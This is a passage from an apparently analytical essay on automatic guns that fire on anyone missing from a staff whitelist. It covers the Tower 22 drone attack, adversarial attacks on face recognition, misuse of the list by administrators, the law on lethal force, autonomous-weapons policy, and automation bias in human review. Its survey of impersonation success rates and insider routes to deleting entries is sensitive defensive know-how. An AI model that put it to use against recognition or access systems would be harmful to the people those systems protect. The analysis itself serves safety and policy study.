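On 28 January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan near the borders with Syria and Iraq. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) reported, citing two unnamed officials, that a US drone had been returning to the base at the same time. In the officials' preliminary account, the defenders might have mistaken the attacking drone for the American one and so not tried to shoot it down.

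About a week later, an initial military assessment undermined that explanation. According to The Washington Post's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*, officials now thought the drone had flown too low for the base to detect. Tower 22 also had no weapon that could shoot drones down, only electronic equipment meant to disable or divert them.

The final investigation contradicted part of this assessment too. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the report and found that an unknown object appeared on the radar screen at about 5:31 a.m., four minutes before the explosion. The watch team and a powerful camera were following the American drone as it landed. Crew members told investigators they had not seen the attacking drone, only two objects that they took for birds or judged too far away to matter. The investigators blamed the crew and its leaders for their "failure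 to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft".

The Post's account doesn't mention anyone mistaking the object for an American drone, although the Army withheld more than half of the report. The friendly drone seems to have mattered mainly as a distraction, and the attackers may have timed their strike for its landing. On this evidence, the object was an unknown that nobody acted on, not an impostor that the base accepted as a friend.

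A stricter test for returning American drones would therefore not have saved the three soldiers, and at a base with working anti-aircraft weapons it could have endangered friendly drones. An alarm would have been far more useful, because the crew could have ordered everyone into the bunkers without knowing whose drone it was. If the alarm had been false, the base's 350 troops would have lost some sleep. The Army later shortened the night shift from 12 hours to eight, sent more leaders to the base and increased training.

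### Inputs made to fool recognition software

Someone can try to fool face recognition by passing as a particular person (impersonation) or by avoiding recognition as themselves (evasion). *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) concludes that these systems remain vulnerable despite their accuracy in ordinary use. An intruder at Kim's site would gain only from impersonation, but the system could kill Kim if someone made Kim unrecognisable to it.

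Reported success rates for impersonation vary widely. In *FACESEC* (2021), attackers without inside knowledge of the software mostly succeeded in less than 10 per cent of physical attempts. Three attackers in *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (2022) succeeded in about 22 per cent of their attempts to pass as someone enrolled. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) reports 88 per cent success against a complete recognition system, and over 96 per cent against the part meant to detect deception. The tests used different software and techniques, so they do not show that systems have become easier to fool.

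Tests on digital images can exaggerate the danger of impersonation at a gate. In *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020), the success rate for impersonation fell by half on average when the researchers switched from digital images to real people in front of a camera. That study found impersonation harder than evasion, but *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* found the opposite, so a buyer cannot assume that a system is safe from either attack.

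The second of these studies also found that attackers did better when more people were enrolled, especially people of similar appearance. Keeping former staff on the list of people the weapon must not shoot would therefore help deliberate impostors as well as chance lookalikes.

An armed system has one advantage over an unguarded door, which is that an impostor cannot keep trying. An impostor with a 22 per cent chance of success at each independent attempt has a 71 per cent chance of getting through the door within five attempts. An armed system would kill the impostor at the first failure, but it would also kill an employee the first time it failed to recognise them.

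Developers also sell software that looks for signs of deception in an image. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested such software for NIST in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*. According to NIST, the test covered 82 algorithms from 45 developers and nine types of deception, including attempts at impersonation and evasion. This software can also reject a real face, so it would increase the number of employees wrongly rejected.

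### Whoever can remove a name

Someone who can edit the list can change whom the weapon fires at without visiting the site, whereas an impostor has to get past the cameras. If an administrator deletes Kim's entry, the system will correctly find that Kim is not on the list, and the weapon will fire. The four cases below are hypothetical and based on how organisations ordinarily run their databases.

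An administrator's mistake can do more harm than a faulty camera. Suppose a clerk means to delete five contractors whose contracts ended in June but selects everyone whose contract began in June, and the command removes 200 people. All of them will fail the next check. One wrong command can affect a whole department, while routine delays in updating records usually affect a few people at a time.

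An outsider with a stolen password could do the same on purpose from another country. The outsider could also keep Kim's name but replace the template with a stranger's, and an auditor who checked only the names would find nothing wrong. Protections therefore have to cover templates, thresholds and entitlements as well as names.

When ownership of a site is disputed, software cannot determine whose orders are lawful. Suppose two boards each claim to run the company that owns the site, and each orders the other's managers removed from the list. The board that controls the administrator's account can put its rivals at risk within minutes, while a court may need weeks to decide who the lawful owner is. If all removals stop when a dispute begins, both sides' managers stay on the list until the ruling, but someone must have the authority to declare a dispute.

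The undisputed owner of a system, or a government, could order opponents removed from the list. A director might want to remove union organisers, or a new minister might want to exclude officials loyal to the previous minister. Guards might refuse an order to shoot these people, but a clerk told to delete 30 entries could regard it as paperwork, especially if the order did not mention the weapon. Where entitlements expire automatically, the director could remove people by not renewing theirs.

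### Protections and their price

A site could require two people to approve every removal from the list. It could also keep a tamper-evident log, which reveals later changes to its entries, and set a minimum wait before a removal takes effect. The wait is most useful if the site immediately tells the person being removed.

| Case | Two approvals | Tamper-evident log | Delay with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
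| Administrator's mistake | Often catch it | Shows which entries to restore | Gives time to restore them |
| Compromised account | Require a second account | Shows which account acted, but not who used it | Lets the victim raise the alarm |
| Disputed ownership | Fail if one side holds both | Preserves evidence for a court | Gives a court some time |
| Order against opponents | Fail if both people obey | Preserves evidence if a copy is out of reach | Lets the victims stay away |

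If two approvers check independently and each misses one wrong removal in 100, one in 10,000 gets through. But if the second approves nine in ten of the wrong removals that the first missed, about one in 110 gets through. If only two people can approve removals and one turns hostile, that person can block their own removal. With five approvers, one person can no longer do this, but any of ten pairs could remove Kim.

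A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to link its entries with a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the data. For entry *n*, the system computes

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

where *e*ₙ is the new entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is the hash function. If someone alters an old entry, every later fingerprint changes. Anyone who has kept a recent fingerprint outside the site can then detect the alteration, but an administrator who controls every copy can recalculate the whole chain. The log adds no delay when an insider turns hostile. It doesn't prevent a wrongful removal either, so at an armed site it might only help the inquest.

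The delay carries the most risk, because a dismissed employee with a grudge stays on the list until it ends. Suppose, as before, that 200 people leave each year, one removal in 100 is wrong, and one leaver in 1,000 returns to attack the site. Suppose also that a one-week delay catches nine in ten wrong removals, and that half of the returning attackers come within that week. Over ten years, the delay would save 18 employees and keep the weapon from firing on one attacker. It would cause more deaths than it prevented only if that attacker killed more than 18 people whom the weapon would have protected and the guards and locked doors could not.

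An insider who starts shooting inside the site is a harder case. If the attack lasts 20 minutes, a one-hour delay in removing the attacker from the list would prevent the weapon from firing on them throughout the attack, just as a one-week delay would. Guards would have to stop the attacker without the weapon, and people might die whom immediate removal could have saved. But immediate removal would help only if someone identified the insider and both approvers responded during the attack.

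Owners will probably want an emergency procedure that skips the delay, but a malicious administrator could declare an emergency to use it. The site could instead let one person immediately lock the doors against an insider and call the guards, but keep the full delay for any change that would let the weapon fire on someone. It would also need to treat a missed renewal as a removal, with the same approvals and notice. Changes to the rules need the same protection, since a director could otherwise set the delay to zero.

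## What the law requires before force is used

Tighter control over the list can make it more accurate, but even an error-free list would not make it lawful to shoot everyone missing from it. In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack enemy fighters, even those threatening nobody at that moment. Outside armed conflict, force likely to kill is lawful only in rare emergencies, usually to stop someone who is about to kill or seriously injure another person.

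Kim's site would normally fall under the stricter peacetime rules, even if it were an army base. A lone robber with a rifle would not start an armed conflict, but an assault by another country's soldiers would. The legal test for using force at the gate can therefore change suddenly, and a staff list does not record the change.

### Civilians, combatants and doubt

The main treaty rules for armed conflict are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish between civilians and combatants, a duty called distinction. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 50, everyone outside the armed forces and a few similar groups is a civilian, and a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

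A complete stranger is therefore a civilian under Article 50, but a target for a weapon that fires on anyone it does not recognise.

| Fact the attacker needs | Article | What a missing entry shows |
|---|---|---|
| The person is a combatant or is taking a direct part in hostilities | 48, 50, 51 | Nothing, because most civilians are missing from the list too |
| No real doubt remains about the person's status | 50(1) | The system does not know who the person is, which is a reason for doubt |
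| The person has not surrendered and is not incapacitated | 41 | Nothing, because no entry changes when someone drops a rifle |
| The attacker has done everything feasible to verify the target | 57(2)(a)(i) | One check has failed |

The Protocol does not express doubt as a percentage. In its *Galić* judgment of 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker could reasonably believe, on the information available, that the person was a combatant. In the earlier example where only one stranger in 3,651 is hostile, a failed match is not a reasonable basis for that belief. In the example of an attack by 20 people, it might be at first, but not once the employees had put on smoke hoods.

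Not all states accept Article 50 in the same form. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only when there is substantial doubt and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The United States has never ratified the Protocol. The Pentagon rejected the presumption in its law of war manual until 2023, when it revised the manual to instruct commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A person's absence from a list of friendly identities would hardly count as such information.

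These rules give less protection to a weapon's own side. Article 49 defines attacks as violence "against the adversary", so a gun that kills a friendly sentry by mistake may not breach the rule of distinction. National military law and safety rules must cover most deaths from friendly fire.

### Surrender

Article 41 protects enemy soldiers who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. These are prisoners, soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender, and soldiers too wounded or sick to defend themselves. The protection lasts as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. It covers anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight.

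This status can change within seconds. A soldier who runs at the fence with a rifle is a lawful target. If he throws the rifle away and raises his hands, shooting him becomes unlawful. If he then reaches for a grenade, he is a lawful target again. He is never on the whitelist, so the list cannot help the weapon determine when he may lawfully be shot. Article 42 also protects people who parachute from an aircraft in distress, as the six Americans did over Kuwait. If they land in enemy territory, they must get a chance to surrender unless they are clearly engaging in a hostile act.

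In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that surrender is hard for a machine to recognise because a surrendering soldier is trying to communicate an intention, which an observer has to infer from the setting as well as the gesture. Raised arms may mean surrender, a signal to other fighters or an attempt to climb a wall. Sparrow doubted that machines could make this judgement reliably in the foreseeable future.

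Image software has improved a great deal since 2015. The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise raised arms, but that is the easiest sign of surrender to detect, and a soldier with a broken shoulder may be unable to give it. People misread surrender too, as the Israeli soldiers did when they shot three hostages, one of whom was waving a white flag. Human judgement is therefore a poor safeguard, but a machine might not have recognised the flag either.

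### When the attacker must verify the target

Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. An operator who picks out one particular truck must check that truck before launching the weapon. Lawyers disagree about what the rule requires when the operator chooses only a category, such as trucks of a certain type, and the weapon finds the individual trucks later.

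The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the operator must finish verifying the target before launch. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that this is impossible when the weapon finds its own targets. He divides verification into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and picking out the individual target. Because the duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, it continues until a person or machine has identified that target. The operator therefore cannot fully meet it when switching the weapon on.

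Before an attack, the law also requires the attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Sari points out that this comparison applies only to attacks on military objectives, so an operator must fully verify the target before they can finish weighing the harm. In 2021, researchers at SIPRI treated it as an open question how long an assessment stays valid after someone activates an autonomous weapon.

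The ICRC holds that a human being must make every legal judgement and may not delegate any of them to a machine. This severely limits a gun that waits for strangers, because nobody can verify a person who has not arrived yet. Sari's view leaves more room for autonomous weapons, since it lets operator and machine share the work. But even under this view, an operator's approval does not settle whether the gun may fire the following night.

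A weapon that fires on anyone it does not recognise would have difficulty meeting the legal requirements under either view. At Kim's gate, the target profile would be "any person who is not on the list", which would include many civilians. The cameras can gather information, the operators can estimate its reliability, and the gun can pick out one person, but none of this determines that person's legal status, whether the check takes place before or after activation.

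### Force outside armed conflict

In peacetime, a person's being an enemy is not enough to justify shooting them, even if they are attacking. The UN's Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990) let police officers fire at people mainly to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. Officers should normally identify themselves and give a clear warning, with time to obey it. The European Convention on Human Rights requires lethal force to be "absolutely necessary" for one of a few aims, such as defending someone from violence.

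Imminence and necessity are separate conditions. A man who has threatened to attack next month may be dangerous, but the threat is not imminent. An armed man on the far side of a locked steel door may be trying to kill someone right now, but shooting him may be unnecessary if the door will hold until the police arrive. A staff list cannot show whether either condition is met.

Courts considered weapons that fire without a human decision long ago. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa ruled on a shotgun that Edward Briney had set up in an unoccupied farmhouse after years of break-ins. The gun pointed at a bedroom door and fired when someone opened it. Briney had boarded up windows and posted "no trespassing" signs, but no sign mentioned the gun. Marvin Katko broke in to take old bottles and jars, and the shot badly injured his leg.

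Katko pleaded guilty to a minor larceny charge, but he still won $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the court upheld the award. It held that an owner may not use a device to inflict force that the owner could not lawfully use in person. Protecting bottles in an empty house did not justify shooting somebody, so it did not justify setting a spring gun to do it. The jury had heard that a spring gun could be lawful against a trespasser who was committing a violent felony or endangering human life.

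Unlike Briney's shotgun, a gun at Kim's gate can spare the people it recognises. It fires on anyone else simply for being present, as Briney's did when Katko opened the door. Briney's farmhouse was unoccupied, whereas the site contains 2,000 people whose lives the owners may defend. But to stay within the rule in *Katko*, the gun would have to establish that somebody was endangering them. An employee shot because the gun didn't recognise their bandaged face would have a stronger case against the owners than Katko, who was trespassing.

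*Katko* is a civil case from one American state, but other legal systems have reached similar results. A British statute of 1861 makes it a crime to set a spring gun intended to kill or seriously injure trespassers, except inside a dwelling at night. Some laws are more permissive for exceptional property. US Department of Energy rules allow protective officers to use deadly force if it reasonably appears necessary to stop the theft or sabotage of a nuclear weapon. Even then, an officer must have reason to think the shot would stop the theft or sabotage, and failing to recognise someone is not enough reason by itself.

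### Prohibition or regulation

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports the ICRC's concern that users have difficulty predicting and limiting the effects of autonomous weapons. The operator may not know precisely whom the weapon will attack, or when and where. In its 2021 position, the ICRC also objected on ethical grounds to replacing human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. The rules on surrender also support treating people differently from objects, since an incoming missile has no protected status that could change in flight.

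The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. Anews reports that the office also fears that weapons targeting people could reach armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, seeks a ban on weapons that target people and on weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control.

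Supporters of regulated use reply that autonomous weapons can only fairly be compared with soldiers, who panic, tire and take revenge. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than people do, partly because a robot does not need to fire first to save itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians.

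Arkin's argument is a good reason to build a machine that can wait, ask questions and risk being hit, but it doesn't support a gun that fires after one failed match. Precise aim does not help much either, because the person the gun aims at and kills may be an employee. For a site like Kim's, supporters would need to show that the system can tell harmless strangers from attackers, and the published evidence on face recognition and gun detection falls far short of showing this.

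If such systems ever become more accurate than guards, people would die under a prohibition from human mistakes that a machine would have avoided. Kim's site would lose little today, because locked doors, alarms and guards would remain lawful, and so would weapons that intercept incoming rockets.

### The US directive

The latest published US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It does not ban autonomous weapons, but their design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each shot. Commanders and operators must also use the weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and their rules of engagement (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

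Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive makes an exception for supervised systems that defend staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks, but only if they target objects such as missiles. An automatic gun that targeted people at a base gate would need the full review, though it could pass.

The nearest American term to a false positive is "unintended engagement". The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the 2012 version of the directive defines it as force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. Kim's death would clearly qualify, because the operators meant to spare Kim. A visiting firefighter's death is less clear, because nobody wished to kill a firefighter but somebody chose to fire on everyone missing from the list. The directive is meant to make failures that lead to unintended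 engagements less likely and less harmful, but it sets no maximum rate for them.

An update to the directive is overdue. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered a yearly review after that. The Pentagon had not released the update by late September and appears not to have done so by early December.

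White House instructions for the update tell agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to ensure that systems are reliable, keep working outside their intended conditions and allow corrective action. The memorandum's accountability section makes commanders answerable for free speech, privacy and other civil liberties, but does not mention mistaken killings.

Senator Ruben Gallego raised that gap the same month in a letter about the revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the revision would prevent autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets from causing friendly fire against American troops. He warned that an adversary could trigger such incidents by manipulating systems that the military had fielded too quickly. He also questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risk.

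Other Pentagon documents point towards greater autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts an action while a human monitors it, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The official was describing current practice, so the statement is compatible with the doctrine's account of a possible future.

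### The UN talks

States have negotiated over autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2026 an expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to a UN transcript, which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, according to another UN transcript.

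IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the two countries forced the removal of a requirement in the UN text that humans review targets selected by AI. At Kim's gate, such a review would have put a person between the failed match and the shot, although that person might still have missed the mistake.

The expert group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. An owner might argue that a gun that fires on people it fails to identify doesn't meet this definition, but the argument is weak because the gun must still detect a person and classify them as unlisted. Sari's proposal to look at how the operator and the system divide the work would leave less room for this argument.

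The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The conference decides by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. On 21 November, the members agreed to develop an instrument within two years.

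The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". But the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and urged states to act on an October resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations.

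Existing humanitarian law applies in the meantime. Even a strict new instrument might not cover Kim's site, because the Convention deals with weapons in armed conflict. A company that installed an automatic gun at its gate in peacetime would be subject mainly to national criminal law, licensing rules and the courts.

### A death caused by a stale record

Suppose the gun kills Kim on a Wednesday because the personnel office will not record Monday's change of department until Friday. No court is known to have ruled on such a death, so liability would depend on general legal principles, which differ between countries. The clerk who entered the change four days late made an ordinary mistake and probably had no idea that it could kill someone. The supplier may be liable if the software was defective, but here the cameras and the database worked as designed.

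The strongest case is against whoever decided that a missing entitlement was enough to justify firing, and against the organisation that adopted the rule. They could foresee the death because late updates are routine. The owners could be almost certain that someone would be killed, even if they could not know who. Under English law, a jury may find that a defendant intended to kill if death was virtually certain and the defendant knew it, so even a murder charge is conceivable.

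*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for AI systems in general, legal foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens, so a deployer cannot escape liability by pleading that the system behaved unpredictably. It cites a 2024 Canadian case in which an airline unsuccessfully argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It also warns of a "legal attribution gap", because courts may struggle to trace harm through many connected systems to a legally responsible person. This could happen in Kim's case, since four different companies may run the systems that carry Kim's record to the gate.

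A human guard who shot Kim could plead an honest mistake. The European Court of Human Rights considered such a plea in *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), after British soldiers had killed three IRA members in Gibraltar. Their superiors had wrongly told them that the three could set off a car bomb by remote control. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed this and did not fault their decision to fire. But it held the state responsible, by ten votes to nine, for poor planning and control of the operation, including its failure to allow for errors in the intelligence. An automatic gun has no beliefs, so a court would look even more closely at the people who planned its use.

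In armed conflict, convicting an individual would be harder. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a late database update does not prove either. Commanders can be liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but only if a subordinate committed one. The state may still owe compensation for an unlawful attack on enemy civilians.

The family of a soldier killed by an automatic gun at the soldier's own base may have no claim in court. Since *Feres v. United States* (1950), American service members and their families generally cannot sue the federal government over injuries connected with military service. An internal inquiry might then be the only body to assign blame, as happened with the captain of the USS Gettysburg. He had decided to fire, but an inquiry into an automatic gun would have to examine the actions of the officers who approved the rule and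 switched the weapon on.

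## Human confirmation and other safeguards

If the gun had needed a guard's approval before it fired, Kim might have survived despite the late personnel record, though much would have depended on whether the guard questioned the system's recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. At an armed gate, it can lead a guard to approve a mistaken recommendation to fire on an employee (an error of commission) or to let an intruder in because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission).

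### How often people follow wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then made a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answers, and did so in 23 per cent of cases. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate rose from 19 per cent among people least familiar with AI to a peak of 29 per cent among those with some familiarity, then fell to 22 per cent among the most familiar.

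The advice was often right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Most participants also had little skill at the task. In five practice rounds without time pressure, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, and guessing would average 2.5. Deferring to an adviser is reasonable for someone who can't do the task, so the result is weak evidence of how a trained guard would behave.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The comparison used only the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which a careful look was enough to identify the aircraft. When the advice was wrong, cadets changed an estimated 8.3 per cent of their answers to match it, against 18.2 per cent for the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues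 suggest that military and AI training may explain the difference, but their design can't confirm it. The cadets also did much better during practice (77 per cent correct against 52), although the estimates adjust for this.

The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. Only about half the trials contained correct advice, so people would otherwise have had to reject nine in ten correct recommendations.

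In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much stronger deference to a robot's advice. In two experiments, with 135 and 423 participants, people saw a rapid series of images, each marked as enemy or civilian, and had to remember how one had been marked. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the participants decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second.

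Participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, so a reluctance to kill gave some protection. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not model real military procedure. The task tested participants' fading memory of a picture, whereas a guard can look at a picture again. Participants also got no feedback on their performance, so they had little chance to discover that the robot's advice was worthless.

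Experts seem harder to mislead when they do their own kind of work, but they are not immune. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on realistic tasks, while many of the others used paid online participants with little reason to check the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their results overall, but wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of about 7 per cent. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

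Experiments on face matching are closer to the guard's task. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Labels showing an earlier decision about the pair shifted the ratings, whether volunteers believed a computer or a person had made it. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which people followed such labels even when told to ignore them. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* reports that the labels have more influence when the faces are masked. A guard would therefore rely on the software most when a face is hard to see, which is also when the software is most likely to be wrong.

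### What the reviewer needs to know

If a guard approved 8.3 per cent of the gate's 2,920 false alarms a year, the gun would fire at employees about 240 times a year. To keep that below once a year, the guard would have to approve fewer than one in 2,920 false alarms.

The approval rate in peacetime might be far lower than in the experiments, where the advice was right about half the time. A guard who sees eight false alarms a day will learn to reject them, and will probably reject the alarm for a real intruder too. Approval is most dangerous for employees when the alarms are usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with those of varying accuracy. A guard who has correctly approved nine shots during an attack may barely look at the tenth person, who could be Kim in a smoke hood.

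A reviewer who sees only the machine's own data can correct its misreading of that data, but not faults in the data itself. If the software mistakes a stretcher for a rifle in a clear picture, the guard may notice. But if rain on the lens has blurred Kim's face, the guard sees the same blur, and if the personnel record wrongly lists Kim as dismissed, the guard sees the same wrong record. The voice check on Lavender's targets had a similar weakness.

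Independent information would help much more. The guard could use a second camera at another angle, speak to Kim over an intercom, or phone Kim's supervisor, who knows about Monday's change of department even if the database doesn't show it. The supervisor's number must not come from the same faulty record, which may list a manager who left the company last year.

The order of the steps also matters. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they receive the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. But their participants had already answered before they heard from the robot, and most still changed their answers when it disagreed. A safer design would record the guard's first answer and hold fire unless the guard and the machine had separately judged the person hostile. The screen should also make it easy to refuse a shot. The *International AI Safety Report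 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. Letting guards approve a shot with one key but requiring a written reason to refuse would make wrongful deaths more likely.

ARI, a US policy group, proposed in 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Citing a laboratory study of drivers and a report on combat identification, ARI argues that people understand almost nothing of a situation in under three seconds and gain little more understanding after about seven. It says that enough time is necessary but not sufficient, and it would exempt time-critical defences. The owner of an autonomous gun at a gate would surely claim that exemption.

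In five seconds, an operator can look at a picture but can't phone a supervisor. An attacker who runs at 5 metres a second covers 25 metres in that time and 300 metres in a minute. A site therefore needs a long approach or a strong door to allow time for a useful review.

Review also takes longest during an attack, when it is most needed. At three minutes per alarm, reviewing eight alarms a day takes 24 minutes. In the earlier example of an attack, the system failed to recognise 20 attackers and 200 employees, and one guard would need 11 hours to check all 220.

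Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that human control over each action limits military robots too much, and that people should instead command them by setting their purpose and limits. That would avoid the queue, but a commander who approves the rules on Monday can't know that Kim will arrive on Tuesday with a bandaged face.

Even a required human step can fail if the operator doesn't understand the controls. Accounts disagree about the human step in the 2003 Patriot missile launch that killed an F/A-18 pilot. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that an operator approved the shot without independent scrutiny, while ARI reports that an order meant only to ready the launchers automatically set off the engagement.

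### Checks that fail together

Suppose Kim needs to pass only one of two checks, a face match or a badge, and each fails once in 1,000 passes. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million passes.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each check's failures come from a cause that disables both. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor, β. With *p* as the failure rate of each check, the probability that both fail is

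β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.000051

With the shared cause, the two checks fail together about 51 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. At the site's 2.92 million encounters a year, that means about 149 joint failures instead of three. A third check with the same failure rate would prevent only about three of the 149 if the shared cause disabled it as well. Reducing the shared part of the failures from 5 to 1 per cent would leave about 32 joint failures, so removing a common cause prevents far more of them than adding another device.

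| Shared cause | What fails together | What could still work |
|---|---|---|
| One personnel record supplies both the badge permissions and the face template | Badge and face check | A supervisor who knows Kim |
| A power cut | Cameras, badge readers and the reviewer's screen | A guard at the gate |
| A protective suit | Face check, and a badge left in the locker | A written list of who put on a suit |
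| Thick smoke | Every ordinary camera, and anyone watching through one | A radio badge or a voice |
| The same software at every gate | Face checks across the site | Software from another developer |

Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article by a defence analyst, makes the last point about AI models in military networks.

A human reviewer who sees the machine's label can be led into the same mistake, so the two checks are not independent. A guard who sees a good picture without the label might mistake an employee for an intruder once in 1,000 times. If seeing the label leads the guard to wrongly confirm 8.3 per cent of the machine's false alarms, both checks will fail together about 83 times as often as they would if they were independent.

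The site could measure some of these joint failures before arming the system. If the checks failed independently, they would fail together about once every four months, whereas a beta factor of 5 per cent would produce nearly three joint failures a week, so a month of records would show the difference. The records would not show causes that appear only in a fire or a power cut unless somebody staged one. Engineers could also switch off one component at a time (a power supply, a database, a network cable) and note which checks stop working.

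Accepting anyone who passes either check makes the system less secure, because an intruder has to defeat only one of them. If each check wrongly accepts one intruder in 100, the pair accepts about one in 50. Requiring people to pass both checks would keep out more intruders, but it would also reject employees almost twice as often as a single check.

### Holding fire and slowing people down

If the system were never allowed to fire on people just because they are unknown, a failed match or a missing entitlement could not cause a false positive by itself. The system would need separate evidence of an attack, such as someone shooting at the guards. It could still misread that evidence, as the software did with the bag of Doritos, and it would not fire on an attacker with a hidden weapon until the weapon came out.

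Brookings describes a proposal by the analyst Larry Lewis to let machines bear more of the risk through "tactical patience". An uncrewed system can wait or move closer to check whether a threat is real, because losing it costs only money. The argument is strong for a robot on patrol but weaker for a gun that protects 2,000 people, since those people may bear part of the risk while the gun waits.

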